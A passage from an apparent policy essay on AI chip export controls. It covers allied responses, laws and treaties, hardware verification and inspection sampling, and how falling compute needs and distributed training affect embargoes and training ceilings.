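Woodward and Rogoyski sum up the likely reaction as "coercion invites exit" and compare it with what happened in satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis, and that possibility helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

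Replacing American AI would be much harder. The EU plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, but it will have to import the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski find no country other than the United States and China on a credible path to building the most advanced models independently. Allies may therefore resent American control for a long time before they can escape it. China has the strongest reason to escape it and the best chance of succeeding.

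### Laws, treaties and verification

A law makes a policy harder to reverse. If Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act, the president couldn't offer Blackwell-class chips to Beijing in trade talks while the ban lasted. But the ban might last only 18 months, much less time than it takes to build a chip industry, and the president would still decide how hard to pursue smugglers. Chip rules also go out of date quickly. A performance limit that covers only the best chips this year may cover ordinary ones in a few years, and Congress might be slow to change it.

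A treaty would bind more governments, but negotiating one could take a long time. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and, by Belfield's account, needed another 13 years to agree on its model for inspections. Chipmakers would release several generations of AI chips in that time.

Better verification would allow rivals to rely less on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments can already inspect data centres, monitor their electricity use and study cloud companies' billing records. Checks on a chip's location are also fairly close to use. Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations and proof of how a developer trained a model would be more useful for a treaty, but both still need research. According to one estimate cited in the paper, such hardware would take 18 months to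 four years to develop, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then chipmaking may have spread to more countries, and suppliers may no longer be able to insist on the new hardware.

Rivals would also have to trust the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on chips that can prove how their owners use them, suggest that the two sides could design the security parts together. If they couldn't agree on a design, each could make its own security processor, and a device would stop working if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would then test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested a share p, and someone had tampered with n devices, their chance of testing at least one of those would be

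1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered device if 1,000 have been altered, but only a 5 per cent chance if 50 have. Fifty devices are too few to train a frontier model, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a finished one. Sampling therefore protects better against secret training than against theft.

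Some proposals would let a regulator disable chips remotely, which could make the commitment problem worse. Buyers of ordinary chips depend on the supplier's government until delivery, but a chip that needs a new licence every month would keep them dependent for as long as they use it. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reassure buyers, although if all of them had to agree, any one could protect a violator by refusing.

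*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that inspectors can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet, if governments let them in. Much of the difficulty is therefore, again, whether governments are willing. A threat to sabotage violators wouldn't remove the need for inspections.

### When the same ability needs less compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research from 2024 that found it halves about every eight months:

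compute needed after m months = compute needed today × ½^(m ÷ 8)

About 3,800 H100s running at full speed for a month could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If the trend continued for four years, about 60 could train an equally good model in the same time. A rival with a sixteenth of the compute needed for today's best model could train an equally good one after 32 months without getting another chip. If its compute also doubled every year, it would need about 19 months. The trend may not continue at this speed, and it may not apply equally to every skill.

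Meanwhile, the compute used for the most advanced models has been doubling every six months. If that continues, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier will need 256 times as much after four years, or the equivalent of nearly a million H100s for a month instead of 3,800.

Sastry and colleagues infer that what a chip embargo can achieve depends on whether a government cares about its rival's AI abilities in absolute terms or relative to its own. If it fears a particular ability, such as finding serious flaws in software, an embargo can only delay its rival in getting it. The delay is useful if people use it to fix the flaws. If the government mainly wants to stay ahead, an embargo can preserve its lead for as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

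Chatham House cites the cheap and capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that AI has outgrown hardware controls. The models are good evidence that reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper, but not that extra chips have become useless, because American companies can apply the same methods to far more compute. If larger training runs stopped producing much better models, the advantage of having more compute would shrink, and so would the delay an embargo could cause.

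Falling compute needs are a bigger problem for a permanent ceiling on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ceiling that experts would lower as algorithms improve, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. But a lower ceiling covers more computers. A regime that began by monitoring a few huge data centres might eventually have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses, which would be more intrusive and much easier to evade. Some specialised models already need far less compute than general ones, so even a strict limit on large training runs could miss them.

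Spreading a training run across several sites makes monitoring harder still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) by linking computers on different continents over the internet. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. It could hide a training run from inspectors who look only for large data centres. But it doesn't create more chips, so an embargo that limits a country's total supply would still slow the training.

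A country also needs chips to run its models, not just to train them. Even if training a capable model took few chips, a rival short of chips could run fewer copies of it and serve fewer people. An embargo could then limit how widely a rival uses AI for years after it stopped limiting what the rival's models can do, though better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to run models.
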